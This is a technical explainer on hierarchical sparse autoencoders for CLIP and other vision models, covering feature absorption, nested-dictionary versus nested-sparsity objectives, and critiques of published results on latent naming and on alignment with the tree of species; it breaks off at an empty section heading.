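# Hierarchical sparse autoencoders applied to CLIP and other vision models

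## Vision embeddings, sparse autoencoders and two ways of nesting them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal vectors of a larger model as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a colour, an object or a type of scene. The method became popular for studying language models, and since about 2024 several groups have applied it to vision models too. In a hierarchical sparse autoencoder, the directions run from coarse to fine, so "animal" might sit above "bird" and "bird" above "rooster". Some researchers build this order into training, while others look for it in autoencoders that weren't trained to have it. Whether the order is really there depends a good deal on the definition of hierarchy, and the literature uses at least three.

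### What CLIP and DINOv2 compute

Most of the experiments concern CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Its vision encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders on large batches of captioned images until each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Models of this family typically learn from billions of image–text pairs, as Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues note in *CFM* (2026).

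Because of this training, one can compare text directly with a picture. To classify a photograph as a dog or a cat, one computes embeddings for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one nearer to the photograph's embedding. One can also name a direction in the embedding space by searching a vocabulary for the word whose text embedding lies closest to it, as *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) does.

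DINOv2, a vision encoder from Meta, learns from images alone, without captions. It is trained to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The lack of captions can affect which concepts an autoencoder later finds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a "pool" group in CLIP that covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, which they attributed to the shared English word. An encoder trained without captions has no such reason to group the two. DINOv2's image embeddings are also more spread out, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.01 between pairs, far lower than in CLIP.

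### One embedding per image or one per patch

Both models are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares, or patches, and compute an embedding for each. These experiments often use CLIP ViT-L/14, where "14" is the side of a patch in pixels. An image 336 pixels wide and high therefore becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. One further vector, the class token, summarizes the whole image, and CLIP compares this summary with the caption.

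A researcher can train an autoencoder on one vector per image or on hundreds. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the single whole-image embedding, while Wittenmayer and colleagues used the patch embeddings. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used both in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They took most of their measurements on the class token but used patch-level embeddings for steering, which means changing a unit's activation to change a model's output. They steered LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images and receives patch-level embeddings from CLIP.

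The choice between whole-image and patch embeddings affects what a hierarchy can mean. Cows and fields often share a photograph but much less often share a patch. In whole-image embeddings, cow and field directions therefore tend to be active together, and a method that infers relations from joint activity may mistake one for a kind of the other. Patches also show where in the image a direction is active, which a whole-image embedding cannot do. Counts of active directions are not comparable across the two settings. Wittenmayer and colleagues allow an average of 12 per patch, whereas Grandien and colleagues allow 64 for a whole CLIP image.

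### The autoencoder

Write x for an embedding. The autoencoder has two steps, here in the form that Zaigrajew and colleagues use:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the embedding, multiplies by a matrix E and adds a second offset c. ReLU then replaces every negative number by zero. The result, z, is a list of activations, one for each unit of the autoencoder. These units are the latents. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D and adds b back, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Column i of D is the decoder direction of latent i, written dᵢ below, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Spelled out, the reconstruction is

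x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average.

The dictionary is usually much larger than the embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents on ViT-L/14 embeddings, which have 768 dimensions. An autoencoder with that many latents could copy its input perfectly in countless ways, and the squared error doesn't favour directions that a person could name, so some rule has to limit how many latents are active at once.

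The oldest sparsity rule adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the activations. It works, but it makes every activation smaller than it should be, because shrinking activations lowers the penalty. TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero, but it uses the same k for an image of an empty sky as for one of a crowded market. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so the market can use more than the sky. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that one image's activations do not depend on the other images in the batch.

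The individual neurons of a vision encoder are hard to interpret. Pach and colleagues show one in CLIP that responds to things as unrelated as cellphones and rulers. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents far more properties than it has neurons, so it stores each property as a combination of neurons. Any one image shows only a few of those properties. If this is right, describing an image with a few active latents from a large set should come closer to those properties than the raw neurons do.

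There is decent evidence for this on CLIP. Pach and colleagues scored latents and neurons by the average similarity of the images that activate them, weighted by activation strength. Even in an autoencoder with exactly as many latents as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the neurons. Extra width cannot explain that gain, so the sparse reconstruction objective is the remaining explanation. However, sparser autoencoders capture less of the embeddings. In the same setup, an autoencoder with a single active latent explained 31.3% of the variance, against 66.8% with twenty and 74.9% with fifty.

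### Feature absorption

Keeping few latents active can conflict with keeping them readable when one property implies another. In an example from Grandien and colleagues, a photograph of a tennis racket should activate a latent for tennis and another for tennis rackets. Suppose the racket latent's decoder direction already contains the tennis direction. The racket latent alone then reconstructs the embedding as well as the two did together, with one fewer active latent, so training tends to leave the tennis latent at zero. The tennis latent comes to represent "tennis, unless there is a racket", and anyone who uses it to count tennis pictures will miss some of the most obvious ones.

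This is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire, or fires weakly, because a more specific latent has taken over its role. Chanin and colleagues described it in language models in 2024. Grandien and colleagues distinguish a hard form, in which the general latent is off, from a soft form, in which both latents fire but the tennis latent weakens as the racket latent strengthens. Counting active latents would not reveal the soft form.

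Two related faults have the same cause, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these faults together. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears and only the specific ones remain, as if the dictionary had latents for rackets, nets and serves but none for tennis. In feature composition, two independent properties merge into one latent, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". All of these faults grow worse as the dictionary grows, because a bigger dictionary has more room for special cases. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a hierarchy, because the general latents that should sit above the specific ones go missing.

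### Two objectives under the name "Matryoshka"

The best-known remedies take their name from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method named after the Russian nesting doll. It trains an embedding so that its first few coordinates work on their own as a shorter embedding. Two groups applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, but they nested different things.

Bussmann and colleagues nest the dictionary. They fix an order of the latents and a list of sizes, and they ask the first m latents alone to rebuild the input for every size m on the list:

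loss(x) = Σₘ ‖x − (b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖²

They add a standard auxiliary term to keep latents from going permanently dead. Their main autoencoder has 65,536 latents and five dictionary sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Latent 100 takes part in all five reconstructions, and latent 60,000 only in the last. In their version, the sparsity rule, BatchTopK, selects the active latents once over the full dictionary, and the smaller reconstructions use whichever of these fall within their range. The nested sizes are meant to prevent absorption. Suppose the tennis latent is in the smallest dictionary and the racket latent is not. If the tennis latent were inactive on racket pictures because the racket latent covered them, the smallest reconstruction would get worse. The design cut absorption sharply in a language model.

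Zaigrajew and colleagues nest the sparsity level. Every reconstruction may draw on the full dictionary, but only on the k strongest latents for the input at hand, and the loss adds up the errors for several values of k:

loss(x) = Σₖ αₖ ‖x − (b + the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the k largest zᵢ)‖²

The values of k are powers of two up to the size of the dictionary. The weights αₖ are either all equal or larger for small k, and the second option favours sparser descriptions. After training, one can apply TopK with any k or use ReLU alone. The design uses several values of k because images differ in how many latents they need, so no single k suits them all. On CLIP, it balanced sparsity and accuracy better than a single k or a sparsity penalty did.

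The two objectives are easy to confuse because each is a sum of squared errors over a growing set of latents, and papers often fail to distinguish them. Zaigrajew and colleagues write in their conclusion that others, including Bussmann and Nabeshima, had independently proposed the same autoencoder. Wittenmayer and colleagues credit the nested-dictionary loss to Zaigrajew where they state it, but elsewhere they cite Bussmann for the autoencoder they use. Grandien and colleagues distinguish the two designs and test them as separate methods. The designs can be distinguished by the names nested-dictionary autoencoder and nested-sparsity autoencoder.

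### The same image under both objectives

A small example shows how much the difference matters. A dictionary has four latents whose decoder directions are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), and its offset b is zero. Latents 1 to 4 stand for animal, vehicle, dog and grass, in that order. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, their strengths are 1, 0, 3 and 2. Because the directions are orthonormal, the squared error of a partial reconstruction is the sum of the squared strengths it leaves out.

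| Partial reconstruction | Active latents it includes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 latent | animal | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| First 2 latents | animal | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| All 4 latents | animal, dog, grass | 0 |
| Strongest 1 (k = 1) | dog | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Strongest 2 (k = 2) | dog, grass | 1 |
| Strongest 4 (k = 4) | animal, dog, grass | 0 |

In a second photograph, the same dog is smaller and further away, and the activations are animal 1, dog 2 and grass 3. All six errors stay the same. The smallest dictionary still contains animal, because the order of the latents is the same for every picture. But at k = 1, the chosen latent changes from dog to grass.

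Only the nested dictionary pushes a fixed set of latents to be general across all images. Its smallest dictionary has to help reconstruct every image, whether it shows a dog, a lorry or a landscape, so training favours latents that are useful for many of them. Nested sparsity ranks the latents separately for each image, so a narrow latent can come first whenever it is strong, and the loss doesn't permanently assign any latent to the coarse end.

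Even the nested dictionary can place a specific latent ahead of a more general one. Putting a latent in first place reduces the first error by the square of its strength each time it fires, so first place goes to the latent with the highest firing frequency times squared strength. Suppose half of all pictures show an animal, at strength 1, and one in twenty shows a dog, at strength 3. The animal latent reduces the error by 0.50 per picture on average and the dog latent by 0.45, so the animal latent comes first. If one picture in ten showed a dog, the dog latent would reduce the error by 0.90 and come first instead. A data set with many dogs can therefore put "dog" ahead of "animal". A strong visual effect that means little to people, such as a white background, can also come ahead of "animal" if enough pictures share it.

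In this example, nested sparsity also rewards absorption, while the nested dictionary penalises it. Folding the animal direction into the dog latent raises that latent's strength in the first photograph to √10, about 3.2, and reduces the animal latent to zero. The nested sparsity errors for k = 1, 2 and 4 then fall from 5, 1 and 0 to 4, 0 and 0, but the nested dictionary's prefix errors rise from 13, 13 and 0 to 14, 14 and 0.

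Trained autoencoders do not follow this arithmetic neatly. Grandien and colleagues trained both designs on the same embeddings and report that both reduce hard absorption, while soft absorption persists. The nested-sparsity autoencoder also produced the deeper set of general-to-specific relations. The terms with large k may partly explain this, since at k = 4 the animal latent can stay active without increasing the loss. The arithmetic for one hand-made image gives a reason to expect a certain structure, but does not show that training will produce it.

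### Three things that people call a hierarchy

The weakest sense is an order of reconstruction, in which one adds latents one at a time and watches the error fall. Zaigrajew and colleagues use this to check that the nested-sparsity autoencoder learns hierarchical structure. They rebuild embeddings from a growing number of activations, strongest first, and show that quality keeps improving where an ordinary TopK autoencoder levels off soon after its training value of k. This property is useful, but we can learn very little about meaning from it. In the first photograph above, adding the strongest latents first reduces the error smoothly from 14 to 5, 1 and 0, yet the order is dog, grass, animal, with the most general latent last.

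In an order of generality, early latents stand for broader concepts than later ones, where a "concept" is whatever a person takes a latent to stand for. Bussmann and colleagues claim that the nested dictionary has this order. Supporting the claim requires evidence beyond reconstruction error, such as a comparison with a classification that people drew up beforehand. An order of generality is still only a ranking, so it can put "vehicle" early and "dachshund" late without implying any relation between them.

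Explicit parent–child links supply that relation. They form a concept graph, in which arrows run from general latents (parents) to more specific ones (children), and a child may have several parents. Wittenmayer and colleagues draw an arrow when the general latent is nearly always active wherever the specific one is. By their definition, a child can be a kind of its parent, as a leatherback turtle is a kind of turtle, or a part of it, as a shell is part of a turtle. They note that nobody had yet extracted such links from a Matryoshka autoencoder, although its training is meant to produce several levels of detail. The links do not require nesting, since Grandien and colleagues built a graph from a plain TopK autoencoder as well.

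Links of this sort are based on joint activation, which can lead to two opposite errors. Things that merely occur together, like a cow and a field, can produce a meaningless arrow, while absorption can hide a meaningful one. If the tennis latent is off whenever the racket latent is on, the two are never active together, so the arrow from tennis to racket never appears, even if the relation is obvious to a person looking at the pictures.

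## An autoencoder trained on CLIP at several sparsity levels

Zaigrajew and colleagues presented the nested-sparsity autoencoder in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They give fairly good evidence that it balances sparsity against accuracy better than simpler designs, though this evidence is less clear-cut than it first looks. They give much weaker evidence that its concepts run from coarse to fine.

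### Training

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on the images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. They subtracted the average image embedding from each embedding and rescaled the result so that the average squared length was 768, the number of dimensions. Their main results are for the smallest of their three dictionaries, which has 6,144 latents. Every decoder direction has length 1, so an activation measures how much its latent adds to the reconstruction.

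The seven values of k range from 64 to the full 6,144. Uniform weighting counts the error at each level equally, so each gets a seventh of the total weight. Reverse weighting counts the error at the smallest k seven times and the error at the largest k once, so the reconstruction from 64 latents gets a quarter of the total weight and the full reconstruction gets about 4%.

The comparison covers ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, TopK autoencoders and BatchTopK autoencoders, all trained on CC3M and tested on ImageNet. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured unexplained variance, cosine similarity and the number of dead latents, which never fire on the training data. They also measured neighbour alignment, which is higher when images that are close together in CLIP stay close together in the autoencoder's activations. For this score they took samples of 10,000 images and looked at pairs that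 are among the ten nearest neighbours in both the embeddings and the activations.

| Autoencoder with 6,144 latents | Zeros | Active latents per image (approx.) | Unexplained variance | Cosine similarity | Neighbour alignment | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty (λ = 0.03) | 92.0% | 490 | 18.5% | 0.928 | 0.727 | 0 |
| ReLU, weak penalty (λ = 0.003) | 64.9% | 2,160 | 0.4% | 0.998 | 0.781 | 0 |
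| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 310 | 17.2% | 0.912 | 0.762 | 335 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 610 | 1.1% | 0.994 | 0.874 | 296 |
| BatchTopK, k = 64 | 87.7% | 760 | 16.2% | 0.917 | 0.769 | 1,477 |
| BatchTopK, k = 256 | 88.2% | 730 | 1.0% | 0.995 | 0.860 | 919 |
| Nested sparsity, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1,050 | 0.7% | 0.997 | 0.809 | 4 |
| Nested sparsity, uniform weighting | 74.8% | 1,550 | 0.2% | 0.999 | 0.848 | 22 |

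The counts of active latents follow from the share of zeros. The alignment of 0.727 for the strong penalty comes from the paper's appendix. The main table lists 0.742 for the strong penalty, but in the appendix that value belongs to a weaker penalty, so the main table probably contains a copying error.

Uniform weighting gives the lowest error. The weakly penalised ReLU autoencoder has twice the error and uses more active latents. Both nested versions also have almost no dead latents, probably because one term of the loss uses the whole dictionary, so a latent can keep learning even if it never ranks among the strongest 64.

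TopK with k = 256 reconstructs almost as well as the reverse-weighted autoencoder. It leaves 1.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.7%, and uses about 610 active latents instead of 1,050. It also has the best neighbour alignment in the table. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite this metric as a strength of their design, but TopK and BatchTopK at k = 256 score better on it in their own results.

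The case for nested sparsity is stronger in larger dictionaries. With 24,576 latents, the reverse-weighted version leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained using about 1,790 active latents, while TopK with k = 256 leaves 3.2% unexplained using about 1,430. The TopK autoencoder also has 6,590 dead latents at that size, compared with 142 for the reverse-weighted version. Part of this gap may be avoidable, because Zaigrajew and colleagues used none of the usual methods for reviving dead latents. The two methods are almost equally accurate on the smaller encoder CLIP ViT-B/16 with 8,192 latents, where TopK with k = 256 leaves 0.3% unexplained using about 530 active latents and the reverse-weighted version leaves 0.2% using about 1,140.

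### Counting the active latents

In the abstract, Zaigrajew and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 at 80% sparsity, meaning that 80% of the latents are zero. The number of latents that fire at a given sparsity depends on the size of the dictionary. In the reverse-weighted autoencoder, which has 82.9% zeros, about 1,050 latents fire for a typical image, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding they describe.

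By Carathéodory's theorem, if a combination of decoder directions with positive weights reproduces an embedding exactly, then a combination of at most 768 of those directions does too. A low error with 1,050 active latents is therefore no evidence that CLIP builds its embeddings from a small number of concepts. A list of 1,050 concepts is also too long to serve as a description of a photograph, and storing the activations would take more space than storing the embedding.

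Still, a low error isn't guaranteed, because the encoder computes the activations with a single matrix multiplication, without any search, and it wasn't trained on ImageNet. Many of the 1,050 activations are also weak, and Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak ones to reconstruction rather than meaning. If they are right, the readable description consists of the strongest few dozen latents, and a claim about sparse concepts should be judged by the error at around k = 64. The headline figures are for the autoencoder with no limit on k.

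The same issue affects the comparison between dictionary sizes. Under reverse weighting, the share of zeros rises each time the dictionary doubles, from 82.9% to 88.4% to 92.7%, which Zaigrajew and colleagues count as an improvement in sparsity. But the number of active latents also rises, from about 1,050 to 1,430 to 1,790. The larger dictionaries have a higher share of zeros only because they have more latents in total.

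A TopK autoencoder with k = 64 should have only 64 of its 6,144 latents active, which would give 99% zeros. The table lists 95%, or about 310 active latents, because Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the limit after training and let every latent with a positive activation fire. BatchTopK autoencoders normally use a fixed threshold after training, but the counts suggest that these had none. One trained with an average budget of 16 latents had about 1,860 active per image in the test.

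This choice makes the TopK autoencoders look less sparse than they are in normal use. It may also reduce their accuracy, since the decoder was never trained to reconstruct from the extra latents. For TopK on images the loss in accuracy seems small, because the error levels off soon after the number of active latents passes the training value. With its limit restored, the k = 64 autoencoder would probably still leave about 17% of the variance unexplained, but with 64 active latents instead of 310.

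Zaigrajew and colleagues made a fairer comparison in one of their smaller experiments. They trained a nested-sparsity autoencoder with two levels, k = 128 and k = 256, and compared it with two TopK autoencoders, one trained at each k. The nested version matched the sparsity of at least one of them and the accuracy of the better one, and reverse weighting did slightly better. This is good evidence that training at several values of k helps, because the result doesn't depend on levels that allow thousands of latents.

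### Rebuilding from the strongest latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for hierarchical structure with progressive recovery, which adds latents one after another, strongest first. At the sparsest settings, the nested-sparsity autoencoder did slightly worse than TopK with k = 32, as expected of a design that has to work at many sparsity levels, but it soon pulled ahead as it used more latents. On neighbour alignment, it overtook TopK with k = 32 at about ten latents, although TopK with k = 256 stayed slightly ahead at the highest latent counts.

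The ReLU autoencoders with light penalties also kept improving as latents were added, though they started out worse. They were not trained at several sparsity levels, so steady improvement alone can't show that an autoencoder has learned a hierarchy. Even 768 perpendicular directions chosen at random would improve steadily if they were added in order of strength with negative weights allowed, and the error would reach zero at the last one. Progressive recovery measures how fast the error falls, and so how well one autoencoder works with different numbers of latents.

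So progressive recovery supports a hierarchy only in the order in which latents are added to the reconstruction. Showing that this order also runs from general to specific would require checking that the strongest 64 latents stand for broader concepts than those added after the first 500 or 1,000. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe this pattern as the idea behind their design, but they didn't measure it. Progressive recovery also doesn't test for parent–child links between latents.

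Some of the paper's examples suggest that the strongest latents are often specific. Zaigrajew and colleagues collected the ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated any latent they could name, from two TopK and two nested-sparsity autoencoders. The named latents include cabbage, bread, sheep and clock, and the pictures often show almost nothing else. In these cases, activation strength seems to depend on how much the object dominates the picture. A close-up of a clock activates the clock latent very strongly, much as the dog latent activated more strongly than the animal latent in the photograph of the dog on the lawn.

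Limiting how many latents can fire doesn't limit how strongly each one fires, so an autoencoder can encode several properties in one latent by giving it a very high activation. Results at low k give some evidence of this. With k = 32, a TopK autoencoder produced 113 activations above 15, and only 6 of them belonged to latents with a valid name. With k = 256, 8 of 12 did, and with reverse-weighted nested sparsity, 8 of 21 did. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried a soft cap, which replaces each activation z with c·tanh(z/c). Small activations barely change, and none can exceed c. In a reverse-weighted autoencoder with 12,288 latents, the cap cut the number of dead latents from 124 to 66 but raised unexplained variance from 0.5% to 0.7%.

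### Naming the latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues give each latent a candidate name by finding the word whose embedding is closest to the latent's decoder direction, so naming needs no images. Their word list contains the most frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web. They centre and scale the word embeddings in the same way as the training data.

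The scores depend on whether the decoder's offset b is subtracted from the word embeddings before the comparison. Subtracting it is a natural choice because the decoder adds b separately. When Zaigrajew and colleagues did so, even the best matches scored only about 0.1 to 0.2. Without the subtraction, good matches scored above 0.42, and more than 95% of the words had the same best latent either way. The researchers left b in and set their threshold on that scale, so a score of 0.42 means little outside this setup.

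A name then has to pass three filters:

- Its cosine similarity to the latent must be above 0.42.
- That similarity must be more than twice the similarity of the next-best word.
- Each latent keeps only its single best word.

| Autoencoder with 6,144 latents | Single best word, similarity above 0.42 | All three filters |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty (λ = 0.03) | 874 | 97 |
| ReLU, weak penalty (λ = 0.003) | 217 | 29 |
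| TopK, k = 64 | 873 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 168 | 134 |
| Nested sparsity, reverse weighting | 237 | 140 |
| Nested sparsity, uniform weighting | 195 | 125 |

In their summary for lay readers, Zaigrajew and colleagues report more than 120 distinct, interpretable concepts. The nested, reverse-weighted autoencoder has 140 among its 6,144 latents (2.3%). The simpler TopK design with k = 64 does better on this measure, with 238 (3.9%). They interpret the overall pattern as support for the view that sparsity makes latents more specialised. Quadrupling the number of latents in the nested autoencoder reduces its count from 140 to 121.

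The other 97.7% of latents may still be meaningful. The word list contains many words with little content, as well as variants such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A latent about equally close to all three would fail the second filter, even if it picked out blue things cleanly. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that these problems with the vocabulary prevent firm conclusions. Their percentages also need care. They report that 1–3% of neurons in the ReLU and nested autoencoders pass the similarity threshold, out of a pool of 37,445. An autoencoder with 6,144 latents can't have that many neurons, so 37,445 is probably the number of words.

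The filters work against general latents, which is a problem for a hierarchy. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that a word such as "mammal" may be close to both a cat latent and a dog latent, which leads to imprecise assignments. They attribute this to decoder directions that aren't quite perpendicular or to gaps in the vocabulary. Conversely, a true dog latent may be close to the names of many breeds, and the automatic filter would reject it because no single word is twice as close as the next. In their manual checks, however, Zaigrajew and colleagues treated a list of breeds as a possible sign of a broader "dog" concept.

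One latent's best-matching words are the fragments "hl", "hri" and "hig", with similarities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43. The captions that activate it most are full of words beginning with h, such as hawk, habitat, holiday, harbour and hen. The latent seems to respond to something broader than any single word, and it fails the second filter because its top two scores are almost equal. A survey that removes latents like this one will undercount the coarse concepts in any hierarchy.

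A latent that passes can still have a misleading name. The captions that most activate the "alcoholic" latent are mainly about beer, glasses and bottles, so "beer" or "drinks" would describe it better. Other names fit well, such as "smile" for a latent that responds to smiling people and "trio" for one that responds to groups of three. Zaigrajew and colleagues also compare each design's best match for "face" and report that only the nested-sparsity autoencoders learned it, but TopK does better in the counts over the whole list of words.

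### Captions as well as images

Naming a latent with a word assumes that a direction learned from images means the same thing for text. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the image-trained autoencoders on CC3M captions, after centring and scaling the caption embeddings with statistics computed from those embeddings. This removes the average offset between image and text embeddings, which occupy different regions of CLIP's space.

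The designs differ far more on captions than on images. The reverse-weighted autoencoder leaves 6.0% of the variance in the caption embeddings unexplained, and the uniform one leaves 2.6%. TopK with k = 64 leaves 76% unexplained. With k = 32 the error exceeds 100%, so always returning the average caption embedding would have been more accurate. Neighbour alignment drops to 0.025 for TopK with k = 64, compared with 0.775 for the reverse-weighted autoencoder.

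This is probably the most striking advantage of nested sparsity in the paper, but removing the TopK limit makes it harder to interpret. On captions, the TopK autoencoder trained with k = 64 fired about 1,750 latents, compared with about 310 on images. The limit would have blocked nearly all of them. These figures don't show how much of the failure comes from a dictionary that suits only images and how much from the firing of many latents that never fired together in training. The weakly penalised ReLU autoencoder, which has no limit to remove, misses only 4.1%, so nested training is not the only way to get good transfer from images to text.

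Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained nested-sparsity autoencoders on the CC3M captions and tested them on both text and images. They conclude that text-trained autoencoders generalise better across the two. Half of the evidence is unusable, because the reverse-weighted, text-trained autoencoder has the same results for captions and for ImageNet: 84.1% zeros, 0.8% unexplained variance, a cosine similarity of 0.996 and an alignment of 0.782. The four standard deviations are also identical. Two such different data sets would not give the same eight numbers, so one set of results is almost certainly a copy of the other. The published ICML version still contains the error.

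The uniform-weighted pair can still be compared:

| Trained on | Unexplained variance, captions | Unexplained variance, ImageNet | Neighbour alignment, captions | Neighbour alignment, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Captions | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.784 | 0.877 |

Each autoencoder reconstructs its own kind of input best. The text-trained one reconstructs images with an error of 1.5%, and the image-trained one reconstructs text with an error of 2.6%. That favours text training, but the errors vary a lot between inputs, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. The alignment on ImageNet is more surprising, since the text-trained autoencoder preserves the images' neighbourhoods better than the image-trained one.

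This doesn't settle whether images and captions share individual latents, because an autoencoder could reconstruct each with a separate set. To investigate this in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on mixtures of image and text embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They scored each latent by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and on text. The score ranges from 0 for a latent that fires only on text to 1 for a latent that fires only on images.

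Most latents scored near one of the two extremes. The pattern was even stronger when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each latent by its energy (its average activation over the data). Nearly all the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction fire only for images or only for text. By this measure, CLIP's representations of a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have very little in common.

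The result is different for the decoder directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected embeddings onto each direction and measured how accurately this separated images from text. Accuracy near 100% means the direction mainly encodes the type of input, and accuracy near 50% means it is almost independent of it. Many directions were close to 50%, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2. A latent can therefore fire only for images or only for text even when its direction is shared by both.

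Papadimitriou and colleagues trace this to the sparsity rule, which can turn a slight difference in the embeddings into an absolute difference in the activations. Suppose a latent needs a projection of at least 0.5 to rank among the strongest and fire, and captions reach up to 0.6 along its direction while images reach only 0.45. The latent then fires only on captions, even though the two ranges overlap almost entirely.

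To find pairs of latents that correspond across the divide, they defined a bridge score. For latent i on the image side and latent j on the text side, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption) over matching pairs) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The average is large when one latent tends to fire on an image while the other fires on its caption, and the dot product is large when their decoder directions are similar. A high score requires both, which excludes pairs that merely occur together. The links often join groups of related latents rather than single pairs, and cover things such as red buses and wooden textures.

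These results are more consistent with those of Zaigrajew and colleagues than they first appear. The "smile" and "trio" latents come from an autoencoder trained only on images, but they also respond to suitable captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues had subtracted the average image embedding and the average caption embedding separately. In the autoencoders of Papadimitriou and colleagues, some of the highest-energy latents separate images from text perfectly, which suggests that the average difference between the two was still in the data. Whether a latent counts as shared probably depends a good deal on this preprocessing step. The naming procedure is more reliable than the firing patterns would suggest, because it compares directions.

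Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that the rare, specific latents are the least reproducible. They trained the same autoencoder from different random starts, paired the latents of two runs one to one, and averaged the cosine similarity of the paired directions. The average was 0.16 over all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 over the 512 with the most energy, which account for 99% of the total. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran a similar check without splitting the latents by energy, and obtained 0.437 for the reverse-weighted autoencoder and 0.688 for TopK with k = 64. In a coarse-to-fine hierarchy, the narrow concepts at the bottom are usually the rare ones, so a latent for roosters is more likely than a latent for birds to disappear after retraining.

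## A nested dictionary compared with the tree of species

Biologists classify living things from broad groups to narrow ones, so photographs labelled by species can show whether a dictionary's early latents are broader than its later ones. Pach and colleagues ran this check on a nested-dictionary autoencoder in an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The early latents were broader, but only by about one rank of the tree of species, whereas the design was modelled on five ranks.

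Pach and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of images from iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. It has 1,536 latents, twice the 768 dimensions of the embedding. The nested dictionaries contain the first 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, sizes taken from the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. The sizes are cumulative, so the second dictionary adds 13 latents to the first three, and the last adds 1,177. The training loss doesn't use the species labels, so the tree affects training only through these five sizes.

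### Placing a latent in the tree

To measure a latent's depth in the tree of species, Pach and colleagues take the 16 images that activate it most strongly, which form 120 pairs. For each pair, they find the lowest common ancestor, the narrowest group that contains both images' species, and note its depth. The root of the tree has depth 0, a kingdom 1, a phylum 2, a class 3, an order 4, a family 5, a genus 6 and a species 7. The latent's depth is the average over all pairs, so a lower average means a broader latent.

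Suppose there were only three images, of a mallard, a great tit and a red fox. The mallard and the great tit are both birds, which form a class, so that pair has depth 3. The fox shares a phylum, the chordates, with the birds but not a class, so the other two pairs have depth 2. The average is (3 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 2.3. If an oak replaced the fox, it would share only the root, which has depth 0, with each bird, and the average would fall to (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1.

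The table lists the results for the latents that each dictionary adds. It also includes their monosemanticity scores, which measure how similar a latent's activating images are.

| Latents | Rank behind the dictionary size | Average depth | Average monosemanticity | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 4–16 | Phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
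| 17–69 | Class | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 70–359 | Order | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 360–1,536 | Family | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

Pach and colleagues conclude from the correlation between depth and level that the nested hierarchy can be aligned with the human one, but the correlation is weak evidence for this. If the levels matched the ranks, the depths would run from a little above 1 to a little above 5. Instead they start at 3.33, fall, rise by almost a full rank and then barely move. The first 16 latents together average 3.0 and the other 1,520 average 4.0, which is the difference between a class and an order. The first row averages only three latents, so one outlier could shift it a lot, and Pach and colleagues give no spread for any row.

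The abstract of an early preprint of the paper included the claim that the hierarchical representations "align well with expert-defined structures". The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 has no such claim in its abstract or main text, and the experiment appears only in the appendix.

### What the depth can hide

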